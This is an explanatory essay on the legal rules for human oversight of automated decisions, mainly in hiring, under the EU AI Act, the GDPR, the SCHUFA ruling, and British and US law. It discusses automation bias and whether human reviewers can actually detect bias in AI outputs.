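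The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. An employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The recruiter has the training and the authority. Whether she is competent enough depends on what she needs to be able to do, and Article 26 sets no minimum hit rate or method of testing her. It also leaves employers free to organise their own staff and resources.

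Employers have other duties that do not depend on the recruiter noticing a problem in a single file. They must monitor the system, tell applicants they are using it, and make sure any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to people's rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer that compared shortlisting rates could find such a reason even if its recruiter saw nothing wrong.

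Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for an appropriate period of at least six months. Six months may be too short, since the recruiter in the earlier calculation needed 39 weeks of decisions to detect a 10-point gap. An employer that routinely deletes logs after six months may therefore lose evidence before it has enough to detect such a gap.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The rule does not explicitly require the two people to have different information or different weaknesses, and if they share both, the second check adds little.

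### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, employers do not yet have to comply with Articles 14 and 26. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by product safety laws. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the same dates.

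Many older systems will be exempt even then. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once someone significantly changes its design. The exemption covers the type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling the same design in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

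In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warning that such a hiring system might stay outside the Act indefinitely. Other critics told Soares that vendors now have a reason to rush their riskiest products to market. How much this matters depends on how often vendors redesign their systems and whether regulators treat a newly trained model as a significant change.

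The Omnibus did not change Articles 14 and 26 themselves, but it weakened a related duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Another amendment could help with aggregate review. Deployers of high-risk systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate, and they must protect the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. This removes one obstacle for employers that want to check whether their shortlists are skewed, but it does not require them to check.

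### Automation bias in the law

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier write that Article 14 is, to their knowledge, the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias, though reviewers are prone to many others. The legislative history gives little explanation for this choice. In an earlier opinion, the European Parliament referred to experiments on over-reliance and warned that people who trust AI too much miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills. The final Act's recitals, which explain its purposes, do not repeat this.

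Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is about whom the Act makes responsible for addressing automation bias. Providers must make awareness of the bias possible, but it occurs among the deployer's staff, and its causes include the reviewer's motivation and how her employer organises the work. A vendor might display a warning beside every score, but a recruiter whose employer expects her to clear fifty applicants an hour would still have no time to disagree. The employer has a general duty to give her training and support, but the Act does not mention automation bias there.

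Awareness is also a modest goal, since many of Vicente and Matute's participants knew that the AI made mistakes and followed it anyway. Their later paper reports that warnings reduced how much of an AI's bias people acquired, so a warning may be worth having, but it is not evidence that its reader can identify the wrong outputs.

Enforcement is harder still. Suppose the recruiter rejects a non-native speaker with a score of 40. To prove that automation bias caused the rejection, the applicant would have to show that she deserved a place and that the recruiter would have given her one without the score. People can reasonably disagree about whether the applicant deserved a place. Even the recruiter may not know what she would have decided without the score, since participants in several experiments misjudged how much AI had influenced them. Researchers can measure that influence by comparing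 a group that saw the advice with one that did not, but they cannot do this for a single rejection.

Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly. It could, for example, require providers to show in trials that people using their interface reject a reasonable share of wrong outputs. A regulator could check this without proving what any user was thinking. Their own proposal is more cautious. They want the harmonised standards, the technical specifications that providers can follow to demonstrate compliance, to refer to the latest research on automation bias and human-AI interaction, so that the requirements can change with the evidence. But the standards are already late, and researchers have not yet found a dependable remedy that a standard could prescribe.

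### When a decision counts as solely automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already prohibits, in principle, decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or to which the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

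A human can enter the process before the decision, which may take it outside Article 22 altogether, or afterwards, as a safeguard for someone who objects. The main guidance on this is the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) by the Article 29 Working Party, a former advisory body of European data protection authorities. According to the summary in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, and a token gesture does not count. *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, in which IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports on the draft version, adds that an employer cannot avoid Article 22's prohibition by having staff rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles.

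The recruiter would probably pass this test because she can change the result, knows her job and reads the file. But nothing in one applicant's file shows the skew, so she can consider everything in it and still approve a biased shortlist.

If a reviewer's involvement is meaningful, the decision is no longer solely automated, and applicants lose the right under Article 22 to contest it. So a conscientious reviewer who cannot detect bias may leave applicants with fewer procedural rights than they would have had with no reviewer. They keep their other data protection rights and can still bring a discrimination claim, but they may not know they have grounds for one.

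The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights group EDRi welcomed a draft compromise in the Council that appeared to drop the change, though the text was still under negotiation.

### The SCHUFA ruling

A human decision may also come too late in the process to matter. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The claimant, OQ, had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

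The Court ruled that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The Court was worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. OQ would be unable to demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which had the information, and the bank would be unable to give her one because it generally lacked that information.

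Under the ruling, a recruiter's signature on a rejection does not necessarily make the process human. If a vendor calculates the scores and the recruiter nearly always rejects low-scoring applicants, an applicant could argue that the vendor's score was the decision. The argument is weaker if the employer runs the system itself, because the Court relied on the risk of a gap in legal protection when three parties are involved.

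The Court did not say what percentage of refusals would be enough. Agreement with a score is an imperfect measure of its influence, because people would often reach the same decision without it. Even advice that people mostly ignore can change outcomes, as it did in the European hiring experiment. The SCHUFA ruling therefore helps against rubber-stamping, but much less against advice that shifts decisions slightly but consistently in one direction.

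### Britain and the United States

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful" human involvement in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act permits most solely automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards, such as a way to contest them. Guidance on AI from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, has described meaningful reviewers as people who weigh up a recommendation, consider other factors and have the authority and competence to reject it. A recruiter could meet this description and still fail to notice bias in the recommendations.

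In its 2025 regulations on automated decisions, California's privacy agency set three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If she meets these conditions, the technology has not replaced human decision-making and the rules on automated decisions do not cover it. This test is clearer and more specific than a general demand for meaningful involvement, and an employer could easily document that a reviewer meets it. But a reviewer who knows how to interpret a score may still not know when it is wrong about a particular group.

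Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required deployers to let people appeal an adverse decision, with human review if technically feasible. Lawmakers postponed the Act in 2025, before it took effect. An appeal can give the reviewer new information, but it helps only people who know enough to appeal.

### Six mistaken assumptions

The EDPS sets a stricter standard in its 2025 paper on human oversight, though it does not offer the paper as legal interpretation. It defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the system's decisions, and effective oversight as involvement that has a tangible positive effect on outcomes. The recruiter would provide neither where bias is concerned, however carefully she read the files.

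The paper lists six assumptions that lead organisations and lawmakers to expect too much from reviewers:

- The system will operate in the conditions its designers expected.
- It will hand over control when a case is unusual.
- Its output will not influence the reviewer's judgement.
- A decision is not automated if a human supervises it.
- The reviewer has real authority to disagree.
- People and machines together work better than either alone.

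An example of the second is Babylon Health's symptom checker, which a British health service offered to patients. It missed signs of serious conditions, including heart attacks, and did not reliably identify cases it could not handle. A rule that relies on human judgement for difficult cases won't help if the system classifies them as routine.

The EDPS answers the fourth assumption with a presumption of automation. If reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as though it were deciding alone and put effective oversight in place. This resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA, but it would also apply within a single organisation. To apply the presumption, the organisation has to know how heavily its reviewers rely on the system, and reviewers' own accounts of this are unreliable. The presumption is more useful if the organisation has the burden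 of proving that its reviewers are independent.

### Evidence before oversight

Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies help governments justify using flawed or controversial algorithms by making it seem that someone has dealt with the risks. Responsibility then tends to shift from the officials who chose the system to the front-line worker who is supposed to correct it.

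If Green is right, an oversight rule can do harm even when everybody obeys it. A welfare office might keep a tool it would otherwise have abandoned as unfair because a caseworker signs off on each recommendation, even though her sign-off doesn't make the tool fairer.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review these justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Applied to hiring, the evidence requirement would mean that an employer had to test whether its recruiters caught errors that disadvantaged non-native speakers. The recruiter would fail this test, so the employer would learn of the problem before any applicant lost a place.

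The proposal is impractical for a small firm, which can't produce hundreds of wrong outputs to test its two recruiters, though a vendor could run one large trial for all its customers. Results from a trial may not carry over to another workplace, since people behaved very differently in the American and European hiring experiments. Recruiters who work without AI also face no such test, so an employer may reject an AI-assisted process and keep a human one that is more biased.

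Some evidence can come only from real use. Nobody could have known that showing risk scores to child-protection teams might reduce injuries until a Colorado county tried it. A sensible version of Green's rule would therefore allow limited, closely monitored trials and require evidence before wider use. The AI Act already has a procedure for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions.

Green wrote about governments, and democratic approval fits private employers less well because a firm's hiring software won't go before a public assembly. A regulator could still require the evidence from both vendors and employers without that approval.

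### Reasons to keep the duty

None of this justifies abolishing the duty of oversight without other changes. A recruiter who notices something wrong needs the authority to act on it. Without a legal duty, her employer could buy a system with no override, or remove the override because it slows the process down. Someone also has to answer for the decision, and the AI Act makes it fairer to hold her responsible by requiring her employer to ensure she has the necessary competence, training and support.

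People who contest a decision need someone who can correct it, and a reviewer who never detects bias against a group can still correct a garbled transcript. For that applicant, this may be the only remedy that works in time. The alternatives can be slow. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later, and the case still had to return to the German court.

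Legislators can keep these benefits without accepting a reviewer as evidence that a system is fair. They could require employers both to appoint a reviewer and to check their outcomes for bias, using the sensitive data that the AI Act now lets them process. They could preserve an applicant's right to contest a decision whether or not a human took part, which would remove the odd incentive in Article 22. An employer accused of discrimination should have to defend the shortlist, even if a well-trained recruiter approved every name on it.
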